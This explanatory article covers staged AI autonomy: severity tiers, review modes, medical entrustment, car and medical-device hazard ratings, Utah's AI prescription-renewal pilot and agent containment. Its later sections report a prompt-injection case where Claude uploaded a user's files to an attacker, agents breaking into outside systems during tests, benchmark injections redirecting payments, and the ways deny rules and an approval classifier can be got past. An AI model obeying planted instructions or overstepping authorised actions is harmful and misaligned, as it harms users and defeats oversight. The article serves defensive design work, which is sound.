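# Giving AI Systems Autonomy in Stages, Starting with Supervised Low-Severity Tasks

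## What staged deployment is and where the idea comes from

In Utah, an AI system built by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a physician to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician still reviews every renewal, but after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month.

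Staged deployment means giving an AI system more authority step by step, with each step depending on its record at the one before. Organisations usually start the system on tasks where an error does little harm, have people supervise it, and give it more authority as its record grows. They do this because tests before launch don't settle how a system will behave on real cases, where it can hurt someone.

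Such schemes sort tasks into severity tiers by how much harm an error could do and how easily someone could undo it. Utah's agreement, for instance, excludes new prescriptions and controlled substances. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that look after companies' IT systems, recommends that the first task be frequent, reversible and automatically testable. Frequency matters as much as low severity, because a task that comes up twice a year won't produce enough of a record to judge.

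### Two senses of "shadowing"

The word "shadowing" causes some confusion because people use it both for a machine watching a person work and for a person watching a machine work.

Shadow mode belongs to the first arrangement. The system receives real inputs and produces decisions, but nobody acts on them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide to systems that learn by trial and error, describes the usual set-up, in which the new system logs what it would have done while the existing controller stays in charge. Engineers then compare the two logs. The guide places shadow mode fairly late, after tests on stored scenarios, stress tests in a simulator and a replay in a "digital twin" (a software replica of the real installation). A canary deployment comes next, in which the new system handles a small share of live work. Full deployment follows only once the team has tested its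 monitoring and its means of reversing the change.

In the second arrangement, supervised operation, the system's decisions take effect while a person reviews them or stands ready to intervene, much as an instructor does beside a learner driver.

Schemes often use the two in that order. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose an agent that begins by only observing how a professional deals with other people. This first level is not strictly shadow mode, because the agent produces no decisions to compare with the human's. At the second level, it drafts work in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of it. At the third, its work is intended for real use, but a person must approve each piece first. At the last, it acts alone under continuous monitoring, and the person steps in for exceptions. The paper states the idea clearly but offers little evidence for it. Weber and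 Taneja tested the scoring and correction machinery on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with a language model as judge, but did not test whether moving an agent through the levels prevents errors.

### The ladder of modes

Most staged schemes can be read as a selection from five modes, which differ in who acts, who checks, and how long an error can continue before someone can stop it.

| Mode | Who acts | Who checks | When someone can still stop an error |
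|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | A person or an existing system; the AI system only records its decision | Staff who compare the two sets of decisions | At any time, since the AI system's decision never takes effect |
| Prior review | The AI system, once a person approves | A person, on every decision | Before the decision takes effect |
| Retrospective review | The AI system | A person, on every decision, afterwards | Only after it takes effect, by undoing it or limiting the damage |
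| Sampled review | The AI system | A person, on a fraction of decisions, afterwards | After it takes effect, if the decision falls in the sample |
| Autonomy | The AI system | Nobody case by case; monitoring software and incident reports remain | When an alarm, a complaint or the harm itself brings it to light |

The biggest change between stages is the move from prior to retrospective review. Under prior review, harm occurs only if the system makes an error and the reviewer misses it. Under retrospective review, the system's error is enough to cause harm, and the reviewer can only shorten its effects. That may be acceptable for a 30-day supply of a familiar tablet, but it is plainly unacceptable for an irreversible payment. A physician who still reviews every renewal reads just as many cases after the change, but patients no longer wait for the review.

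Reviewing a sample of decisions takes much less labour than reviewing all of them, but it doesn't guarantee that someone will look at any given case. Suppose a system makes the same mistake ten times in a month and reviewers check a random 5% of its decisions. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten mistakes is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the reviewer must still recognise it.

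Driving doesn't fit the table neatly, because a car cannot pause for approval of each turn of the wheel. Instead, a safety driver supervises without reviewing individual decisions and can step in to stop an error within a second or two, while it is still unfolding. Software agents can pause, and products such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code use permission prompts to request a person's approval for individual actions.

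Real schemes combine human review with limits on what the agent may do. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) sets out four tiers for agents that help companies test and release software. The agent first recommends actions, then acts with a person's approval, then acts alone within narrow bounds, and finally acts broadly, subject to a kill switch and continuous audit. In the third tier, for example, an agent may withdraw a faulty release on its own while the release reaches no more than 20% of traffic. Nobody reviews the decision beforehand, but a wrong one can affect only part of the service.

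A system can also have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and agents, includes a sample policy that works this way. In shadow mode, the organisation only keeps a record. In a trial, people review everything. After the trial, they still review everything in tasks marked high or critical in severity. For other tasks, the depth of review depends on a confidence figure attached to the output: full review below 0.70, a spot check from 0.70 to 0.85, and sampling or no review above that. The policy is an illustration, and CHAP leaves each organisation to set its own. In this example, severity limits how far review can be relaxed, since a good record moves routine tasks down to sampling but leaves critical ones under full review. The policy also has a weakness, because a confidently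 wrong answer on a routine task gets the least scrutiny.

Promotion and demotion mean widening or narrowing the system's authority in response to evidence. Several proposals make promotion harder than demotion. In *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, a system must complete a minimum number of work cycles at its current tier without a critical error before it can be promoted. The minimum rises from three cycles at the bottom to eight for the top tier. A critical error leads to immediate demotion, which any team member can trigger without formal approval. In Weber and Taneja's proposal, a person must authorise each promotion based on the evidence, but the software automatically demotes the agent when people have to correct its work too often. The argument for this asymmetry is that a premature promotion can do much more harm than a needless demotion, which adds some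 hours of review. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* adds that a system should also be demoted if its input data change, returning to shadow mode until there is fresh evidence.

### Entrustment in medical training

Medicine worked through the same problem long before software did. *Bringing competencies closer to day-to-day clinical work through entrustable professional activities* (ten Cate, Tobin and Stokes, 2017) notes that doctors learned on the job for centuries, as apprentices. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, has described the difficulty with apprenticeship as a paradox, which the American Medical Association (AMA) cites in an issue brief on supervision. Patients deserve the best care, and experienced clinicians give it, but trainees start with no experience and have to gain it. Supervision resolves the paradox by giving the patient the benefit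 of an experienced clinician while the trainee gets practice.

In 2005 ten Cate proposed the entrustable professional activity as a unit for deciding how much supervision to give. It is a piece of real clinical work, such as caring for a healthy newborn or performing a caesarean delivery, that supervisors can hand to a trainee once they trust the trainee to do it. Supervisors grant this trust one activity at a time, so a young doctor may examine newborns alone and still need a senior colleague in the room for a resuscitation.

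Schumacher, West and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, show how finely supervisors can grade a trainee's independence. For most of the 17 activities they studied, the scale had eight levels. At the lowest level, the trainee may only observe. Over the next five, the supervisor works alongside the trainee, then stands in the room ready to step in, then waits nearby and double-checks all findings, then double-checks only the key findings, and then reviews the findings from a distance. Level seven is unsupervised practice and level eight is supervising others. The scale closely resembles the ladder for AI systems, which also moves from checking everything to checking a part.

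The study covered 1,987 paediatric residents (doctors in specialist training) at 23 US programmes, whose committees reported how much supervision each resident needed. By the end of training, at least 90% of residents were judged ready for unsupervised practice in only 8 of the 17 activities. The average graduate could hand a patient over to a colleague without supervision, but still needed supervision to manage common behavioural and mental health problems. The study did not compare the committees' judgments with patient outcomes. Still, they are evidence against giving a person a single grade of trust for all activities, and the same argument applies to an AI system.

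The same task can call for different supervision from case to case. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior medical student who takes a patient's history. The supervisor might rely on the student's summary for a 29-year-old woman with a cough, but would have to reconsider for a 49-year-old man with a cough and chest pain, because a missed detail could do more harm.

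Educators have begun to apply the idea to AI. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) propose that medical schools judge an AI tool, such as one that screens applications, by the qualities they look for in a trainee: ability, integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). They also propose an entrustment scale for AI.

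Two limits of the analogy matter for staged deployment. First, an AI system can be updated overnight. A resident whom a hospital entrusts with an activity on Friday will be much the same on Monday, but a vendor can replace a model over the weekend, and the track record then belongs to a system that no longer makes the decisions. Second, an AI system can be copied, so one promotion can put thousands of instances to work at once.

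An AI system can also make the same error everywhere at once. Because copies of one model share the same blind spots, a misreading of an unusual drug label may recur on the same day in every clinic that uses the model. Medical residents have different blind spots, so a colleague will often notice what one of them missed. An error that belongs in a low-severity tier when it happens once may not belong there when it happens ten thousand times before anyone notices. But a fault found at one site can also be corrected at all of them.

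### Levels of autonomy for cars and for agents

Discussions of staged deployment often use the levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body, which run from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver must take over when prompted. At Level 4 the car needs no human fallback within a defined area and set of conditions. The levels describe what a system is designed to do, not how far a company currently trusts it. A company may test a Level 4 system for years with a safety driver at the wheel, as Waymo did before it began carrying riders with no human driver in the car.

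*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an AI agent's autonomy from its capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to act without its user's involvement, and treats this as a choice. By this definition, a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has less autonomy than a crude one that runs unattended. Staged deployment depends on this distinction because it keeps a system's authority below its apparent ability until the system's record justifies more.

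Their five levels are defined by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and tasks with the agent, and a consultant gives it feedback and direction while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The approver's role is looser than prior review, under which a person must approve every decision. With an approver, much depends on whether the agent, or the person who configured it, has correctly identified the consequential actions.

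Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to handle the overnight update. An outside body would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or working environment could void the certificate, and the developer would then have to apply again, with a quicker procedure for minor changes.

### Three open questions

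Whether all this makes AI systems safer depends on three things that the schemes themselves mostly assume.

One question is whether staging by severity works. That depends on whether people can tell in advance which tasks are harmless, and whether concentrating human review on the dangerous ones leads to fewer serious errors than spreading it evenly.

Another question is whether supervisors can stay alert. The measure is the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that its supervisor detects. Automation complacency lowers the catch rate because people check an automated system less when it usually works. Automation bias, the habit of following an automated recommendation over other evidence, including one's own judgment, also lowers it. Both can distort the record used to decide whether the system gets more autonomy. Weber and Taneja concede that, under their own promotion rule, a low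 rate of corrections may come from a competent agent or from a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully.

The last is transfer, the degree to which performance in one severity tier predicts performance in a higher one. A thousand correct renewals of blood-pressure tablets are good evidence about the next renewal, but it is harder to say how much they reveal about a decision that could kill someone. Anyone who plans to move a system from low-severity tasks to higher-severity ones needs to answer that question.

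## Sorting tasks by the harm an error could do

Before an organisation starts an AI system on low-severity tasks, it has to identify them. It can list every action the system could take and ask four questions about each. What is the worst harm an error could plausibly do? Could anyone undo that harm? How many people would it affect? How long would staff have to notice the error before the harm was done?

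The list should name actions, not jobs. "Customer service" is too broad for a single rating because it includes both answering a question about opening hours and deleting an account. The list should also cover everything the system is able to do, including actions its owners never intend. Omissions matter because most software-related accidents come from flawed or missing requirements, not coding errors, according to a comparison of six safety standards by Volpe, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation.

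Engineers look for omissions with a hazard and operability study, a technique that began in the process industry. For each function, they ask what would happen if it did too much or too little, worked in the wrong direction, or ran when nobody had requested it. For a $40 refund, the errors might include a refund of $4,000, a charge instead of a credit, and a payment to someone who never bought anything.

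Here is how the ratings might look for an imaginary customer-service agent:

| Action | Worst plausible harm | Can anyone undo it? | Who is affected | Time to notice an error | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply for staff to send | A few wasted minutes | Yes | One employee | Until someone sends it | Low |
| Refund $40 | A loss of $40 | Usually | The company | Weeks | Low |
| Email every customer about a price change | Customers act on a wrong price | No, though a correction can follow | Every customer | None | High |
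| Delete a business customer's account | Loss of records worth $50,000 | No | The customer and its staff | None | High |

A task's tier should depend on the worst answers to the questions about harm, not on the average. For example, an email with an error in it does little harm to each reader, but it reaches all of them at once and nobody can recall it. The answers also depend on one another, since an error that staff could reverse on Monday may be permanent if they don't catch it until Friday.

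### How the car industry rates hazards

ISO 26262 is a voluntary international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers take a hazard, such as the car steering when nobody told it to, and imagine it in a particular driving situation. They then score three things:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or life-threatening ones that the victim may not survive).
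- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the car is to be in that situation.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and measures how easily the driver or someone nearby could avoid the harm by reacting in time.

A table converts the scores into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. A hazard below A is rated "QM", for quality management, and needs only normal quality control. When every score is at least 1, the level depends only on their sum. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Engineers repeat this for each driving situation and assign the hazard the most demanding level they find.

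The controllability score lowers the risk rating when a human supervisor can control a failure. The same potentially fatal failure in an everyday situation gets a B if the driver can easily control it (3 + 4 + 1) and a D if the driver can't (3 + 4 + 3). A rating based on attentive supervision is therefore valid only while the supervisor stays attentive, and an organisation that plans to withdraw the supervisor should rate the task again without one.

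Low scores for exposure and controllability can also cancel out a high score for severity. Volpe gives the example of a driver who leaves adaptive cruise control on while taking a curved motorway exit. The radar may not reach far enough round the bend, so the car may hit the vehicle ahead. This hazard has the top severity score, but it is rated QM because the situation is uncommon (E2) and the standard's examples treat the loss of a driver-assistance system as easy to control (C0 or C1). Another driving situation might still raise the final level, but Volpe doubts that anyone has shown this one to be so easy to control, given the trouble pilots have had sharing control with cockpit automation.

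Volpe notes that people are bad at estimating the probability of rare events, and that records from older systems may not apply to a new design. Without valid statistics, it says, the most conservative approach is to assume the dangerous situation will occur and rate it by severity alone. DO-178C, the aviation industry's software guidance, already does this. Some in the car industry object to the cost, while others reply that mass production spreads it over many vehicles.

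It is sensible to sort a new AI system's tasks into tiers by severity alone, because the system has no record from which to estimate an error rate. This also keeps the harm an error could do separate from how often the system makes errors, which can be estimated once it has a record.

### How medical regulators rate software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, proposed a simpler scheme in 2014. Its *Software as a Medical Device* places software in one of four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), based on the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the software's output.

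A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. It is serious if timely treatment matters for avoiding irreversible harm but a delay of a few hours usually doesn't. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and predictably and need only minor treatment. The software's output can be used to "treat or diagnose", which leads to action immediately or soon. It can also "drive" care by guiding the next test or treatment, or "inform" care, with no action expected in the near term.

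| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Skin cancer software illustrates the second factor. Software that decides whether a mole is malignant is in category IV. Software that tracks the mole's growth is in category III, even though the disease is equally dangerous, because it supplements other information a clinician uses for the diagnosis.

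Two further rules guard against ratings that are too low. Software meant for several conditions gets the highest category that any one of those conditions would warrant. When lay people use software for a serious condition without professional support, the condition counts as critical. IMDRF doesn't always follow the second rule in its own examples. It puts a calculator that helps diabetic patients work out their insulin doses in category II, although the rule would make it category III for patients who use it without professional support.

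Unlike the car standard, the matrix never lowers a rating because a situation is rare. But it doesn't account for how many patients one error could affect, or whether anyone checks the output before it takes effect. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) adds both concerns without replacing the matrix. It recommends that developers consider how fast a product can spread and how independently it acts. For example, software that clears normal results by itself but sends abnormal ones to a clinician is "conditionally" autonomous. The document also counts indirect harm, such as late or biased information that makes care less effective. It gives no formula for turning these factors into a category, so the developer or regulator must judge.

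### Utah's list of 192 drugs

In one real example of such sorting, the Utah Department of Commerce's agreement with Doctronic lists 192 drugs for which the company's AI system may renew prescriptions. Many are mild, such as vitamin E and the hay fever tablet loratadine. But the list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots. Too much of either can cause a fatal bleed, and a gap in treatment can lead to a stroke. Flecainide, also on the list, treats an irregular heartbeat but can itself cause a deadly one, especially in people who have had a heart attack.

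Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, the company's current list of 190 drugs, excludes controlled substances, injectables and drugs for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. These exclusions are easy to apply, but they are a poor guide to the worst harm an error could do. For example, they don't cover apixaban, a blood thinner, because it is a tablet with no appeal to drug abusers.

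The case for calling a flecainide renewal "low risk" therefore rests on the limits placed on the system. It can only extend a licensed clinician's existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, and it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. If the national prescription network shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician. Patients must also see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

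Refusing to renew a prescription can also do harm, because a patient who runs out of apixaban loses protection against strokes. According to Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. It may therefore be fairer to compare the AI's decisions with a clinician's hurried approval or a missed dose than with a careful consultation.

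The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) disagrees. In a letter asking the state to suspend the programme, it argued that every refill calls for a fresh look at the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. This objection is strongest for the most dangerous drugs on the list, where renewing a prescription unchanged can be an error. If a patient's kidneys have weakened, last year's dose of rivaroxaban may now be too high. If a patient on flecainide has since had a heart attack, that drug may now be the wrong one.

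Doctronic's system asks about new medical events, side effects, other medicines and blood tests, and it refers complicated cases to a physician. But the task is low risk only if the system asks the right questions and recognises a worrying answer. The trial is supposed to test that ability, so the argument that the task is low risk is partly circular.

The inclusion of ketorolac, a strong painkiller, is hard to explain under any interpretation of the list. Its US label limits treatment to five days because of the risk of bleeding and kidney damage, but the shortest renewal in the scheme is 30 days. The system may well refuse every request to renew ketorolac, but a list that sorted drugs by harm would have excluded it.

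IMDRF's matrix would rate the system much higher than the word "routine" suggests. Under its rule for software with several uses, the whole product takes the category of its most dangerous use. Because patients use the system themselves, atrial fibrillation, the heart condition for which many people take apixaban, would count as critical unless the pharmacist's involvement qualifies as professional support. That puts the system in category III if its output drives care and category IV if it treats. The matrix is not law in Utah, and the state was free to weigh the benefits of access, but it could have put the clot-preventing drugs and flecainide in a separate tier. The review phases are based on the number of patients regardless of drug, so the system could complete them with hardly any flecainide cases.

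The boundary may also move. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that the company left out injectables for safety but hopes to add some once the system has proved itself. He also sees prescriptions for conditions such as strep throat as low risk, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). But strep throat is usually treated with a short course of antibiotics, which Doctronic lists among the "higher-risk" medicines it excludes. More importantly, treating a new infection means starting a drug, so the main argument for calling renewals low risk would not apply.

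### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated how often software agents take dangerous actions. It used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by an agent, such as running code or sending a message. The calls came from the service through which other companies build on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude classified each action from its context and judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, irreversible. About 80% of all the sampled actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

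If these figures are roughly right, it would be practical for a person to review every irreversible action beforehand, since they would see only about eight actions in every thousand. This assumes the software can correctly identify which actions are irreversible.

The figures have several weaknesses. Anthropic treats its estimate of human involvement as an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But the estimate could also miss some human review, since a customer's staff may check work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, not real work. Sampling by action gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find and fix.

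How much harm an action could do is a separate question from whether it can be undone. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is usually harmless. An agent that takes a hospital's records offline for an hour could hurt someone, even though the action is reversible.

Anthropic also found that people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. The company suggests that this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and because experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also set them harder tasks. Complex tasks aren't always the ones where an error would do the most harm, but the finding suggests that human attention may not go to those tasks unless someone directs it there.

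### Why expected loss is a poor guide

Ranking tasks by expected loss, which is the number of errors multiplied by the cost of each, can put a task with small errors above one with far costlier errors. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 refunds a month of $40 each and gets 2% of them wrong. Those 200 errors give an expected loss of $8,000. The same agent deletes 100 accounts a month and gets 0.1% wrong, and each wrong deletion costs $50,000. That averages a tenth of an error a month, for an expected loss of $5,000.

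By this measure refunds are the bigger problem, but deletions still belong in the higher tier, partly because each check prevents far more loss there. The expected loss is 80 cents per refund and $50 per deletion. If a check costs $5 and catches every error, checking all the refunds would cost $50,000 to save $8,000, while checking all the deletions would cost $500 to save $5,000.

The company also has a much less reliable estimate of the error rate for deletions. With 200 wrong refunds a month, it will soon have a good estimate of the 2% error rate for refunds. A 0.1% error rate on 100 deletions a month produces one error every ten months on average, so that figure will be little more than a guess for a long time. If the true rate were 0.16%, the two expected losses would be equal. If it were 1%, deletions would cost an average of $50,000 a month, but the company would still have a 37% chance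 of seeing no errors in the first month (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Finally, wrong refunds cost about $8,000 every month, which the company can budget for and partly recover, whereas wrongful deletions happen in only about one month in ten but permanently destroy a customer's records.

### Where sorting goes wrong

Even a careful sorting can leave a rare severe case in a mild category. Resetting a password is usually routine, but an error could do serious harm if the account belongs to the administrator of a hospital network. IMDRF's solution is to rate the whole category by its most severe case, but an organisation that did this everywhere would soon have people approving almost everything. Splitting the category is better when the system can recognise the exception from data it already has, such as the type of account, the size of a payment or the name of a drug. When the system can't detect the exception,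 such as a heart attack that the patient hasn't mentioned, the whole category needs the higher tier.

Small harms can also add up. A single wrong refund costs $40, but a faulty update could make every refund wrong. At about 333 refunds a day, the company would lose roughly $13,000 if it noticed within a day and $400,000 if it took a month, which is eight times the cost of a wrongful deletion. A task therefore needs one rating for a single error and another for the same error repeated until someone notices. A cap on the agent's total daily refunds would lower the second rating without affecting the first.

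Some repeated harms never show up as a large sum. An agent might reject valid claims slightly more often when customers write in their second language. Each rejection is minor and looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who reads cases one at a time is unlikely to see the pattern, and someone has to compare results between groups to find it.

The hardest problem is that steps which are harmless individually can cause harm together. Deleting a backup seems safe while the original files exist, and deleting the originals seems reversible while there is a backup, but an agent that does both has destroyed the data, even though each action deserved its low rating on its own. Anthropic's estimate of 0.8% could leave out cases like this because its researchers had to judge each action in isolation and couldn't reconstruct the sequences.

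Car engineers face a similar difficulty. Volpe notes that fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to the failures of individual parts, works poorly when all the parts function correctly but interact dangerously. Volpe also describes a newer method, system-theoretic process analysis, which treats safety as a control problem. Analysts ask when each command would be unsafe. For the agent, "delete the backup" would then be a low-severity action only while the original files exist, and the software would have to check that they do before deleting anything.

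Nobody can rate every possible sequence this way, since an agent with just 20 actions has 400 sequences of two steps and 8,000 of three. A more practical approach is to start from the few outcomes the organisation most needs to prevent, such as permanent loss of customer data, and work backwards to the combinations of steps that could cause them.

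## Restricting what a software agent may do

Once an organisation has sorted an agent's actions into tiers, it has to enforce those tiers. Written instructions aren't enough, because a language model may misread them or follow instructions that an attacker has planted. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes supervision, in which someone checks what the agent does, from containment, which limits what the agent can do.

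For the imaginary customer-service agent in the previous section, a mix of the two might look like this:

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent can look up orders but not change them | It can pass on private data |
| Isolated workspace | It tries out new email templates on a copy of the system with no network connection | Someone may have left a connection open |
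| List of allowed actions | It can issue refunds but not gift vouchers | It can refund the wrong customer |
| Spending cap | $40 per refund and $15,000 per day | Every refund under the cap can be wrong |
| Permission prompt | A person must approve any email to more than 50 customers | The person may approve it without reading it |
| Outright refusal | It can never delete a business account | Staff have to do this work themselves |

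*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, ties such limits to an agent's record. Every new agent starts with permission only to read and list, however well it did in tests. At the next tier it can also write data, but a person must approve high-risk actions. The tier after that lets it execute and modify, and the top tier gives it full access, with an audit afterwards. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tier, so the limits hold even if the agent tries to exceed them. The gateway blocks any action that no rule permits, and a rule forbidding an action overrides any rules that permit it.

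AWS reports no results from using the design. At the top tier, the design relies on automated checks rather than a person to stop a bad deletion. The sample CHAP policy described earlier is more cautious because it never relaxes review of critical tasks.

### Isolation and its gaps

A sandbox is a closed-off area where an agent can work without affecting the rest of the computer. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and edit those in its workspace, but blocks network access by default. Anthropic says this cut permission prompts by 84%, because most actions inside the sandbox no longer needed approval.

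Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has a stronger barrier because its users often can't judge whether a command is safe. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user shares with it. The user can make each folder read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last setting blocks one kind of irreversible action while allowing ordinary editing, but the agent can still ruin a file by overwriting it.

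Isolation can fail through a connection the agent needs. In one case reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in a Cowork folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to work, and approving an address allowed everything the agent could do there. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own credentials.

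In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected a supposed simulation to the internet. So an organisation that rates an action as harmless because it happens in a test environment needs to check that the environment is isolated.

### Why a list of tools is a blunt limit

A list of allowed tools doesn't control how the agent uses them. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 97 simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a monthly rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the notice to redirect a different monthly payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that allows the tool by name allows both.

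The researchers generated thousands of actions that the tasks didn't need and recorded which ones each defence would permit. They weighted each action by its potential harm:

- **1** for a reversible action that affects only the user, such as reading a file
- **3** for a reversible action that affects someone else
- **9** for an irreversible action that affects only the user
- **27** for an irreversible action that affects someone else or moves money

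Allowing only the tools that each task required still left 36% of the weighted total open. Rules that also fixed details such as the recipient and the amount left 0.2% open. But the researchers wrote those rules from the benchmark's solutions, which nobody has for a new task. Even with the solutions to work from, their rules blocked a necessary action in 21 of the 92 tasks where they could check this.

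Outright blocks are useful for the few actions an agent should never take. In Claude Code, a "deny" rule blocks matching commands in every mode, according to *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's documentation for the product. But the rule matches the command as written, so a different command with the same effect may get past it. A deny rule works best alongside a sandbox, which restricts what commands can do.

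### One command under manual approval and auto mode

An example from Anthropic's log of past incidents shows how Claude Code's two main modes differ. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, selects those that match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them.

In manual mode, Claude Code first compares the command with the user's rules. A "deny" rule blocks the command, and an "allow" rule lets it run. If an "ask" rule applies, or no rule does, Claude Code shows the user the command and waits for permission. The value of this prior review depends on the user noticing that the command would delete shared branches as well as the user's own copies.

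In auto mode, a classifier (a second AI model) does most of the reviewing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, and the current documentation describe the steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's rules, but sets aside any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most of those in the project folder without review. Deleting branches on a server is neither, so the command goes to the classifier.
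3. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, since either could contain a persuasive case for a bad action.
4. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the command, it reasons at more length about whether the user authorised it. The request was vague and the deletion is irreversible, so it blocks the command.
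5. Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer option, such as deleting only local branches, or asks the user. If the user then names the exact branches to delete, the classifier can accept that as approval for this one action.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. This reduces the agent's autonomy only briefly, because auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. When the agent runs unattended, there may be nobody to ask. In March, Anthropic said Claude Code would end the run in that case. According to the current documentation, it refuses the action but lets the agent continue, so the agent can keep trying despite repeated refusals.

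The classifier's longer second check reduces needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The quick check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, compared with 0.4% for the full process. Anthropic also tested 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick check missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

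In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when one user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

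Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers or staff depend on. The classifier blocks production releases by default, but a user's request can override many of its blocks. An organisation that wants a person to decide every time can write an ask rule, which makes Claude Code request approval even in auto mode. Telling the agent to wait for approval is less reliable, because Claude Code may drop that instruction when it shortens a long conversation.

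Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most Claude apps, and according to the current documentation, it is now the default in terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode. Most new users therefore start with a level of autonomy that earlier users had to choose, without first spending a period reviewing the agent's actions before they run.

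### Earned trust or erosion?

Users were already loosening the limits before auto mode existed. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

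Anthropic interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. Its internal figures are consistent with this interpretation. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

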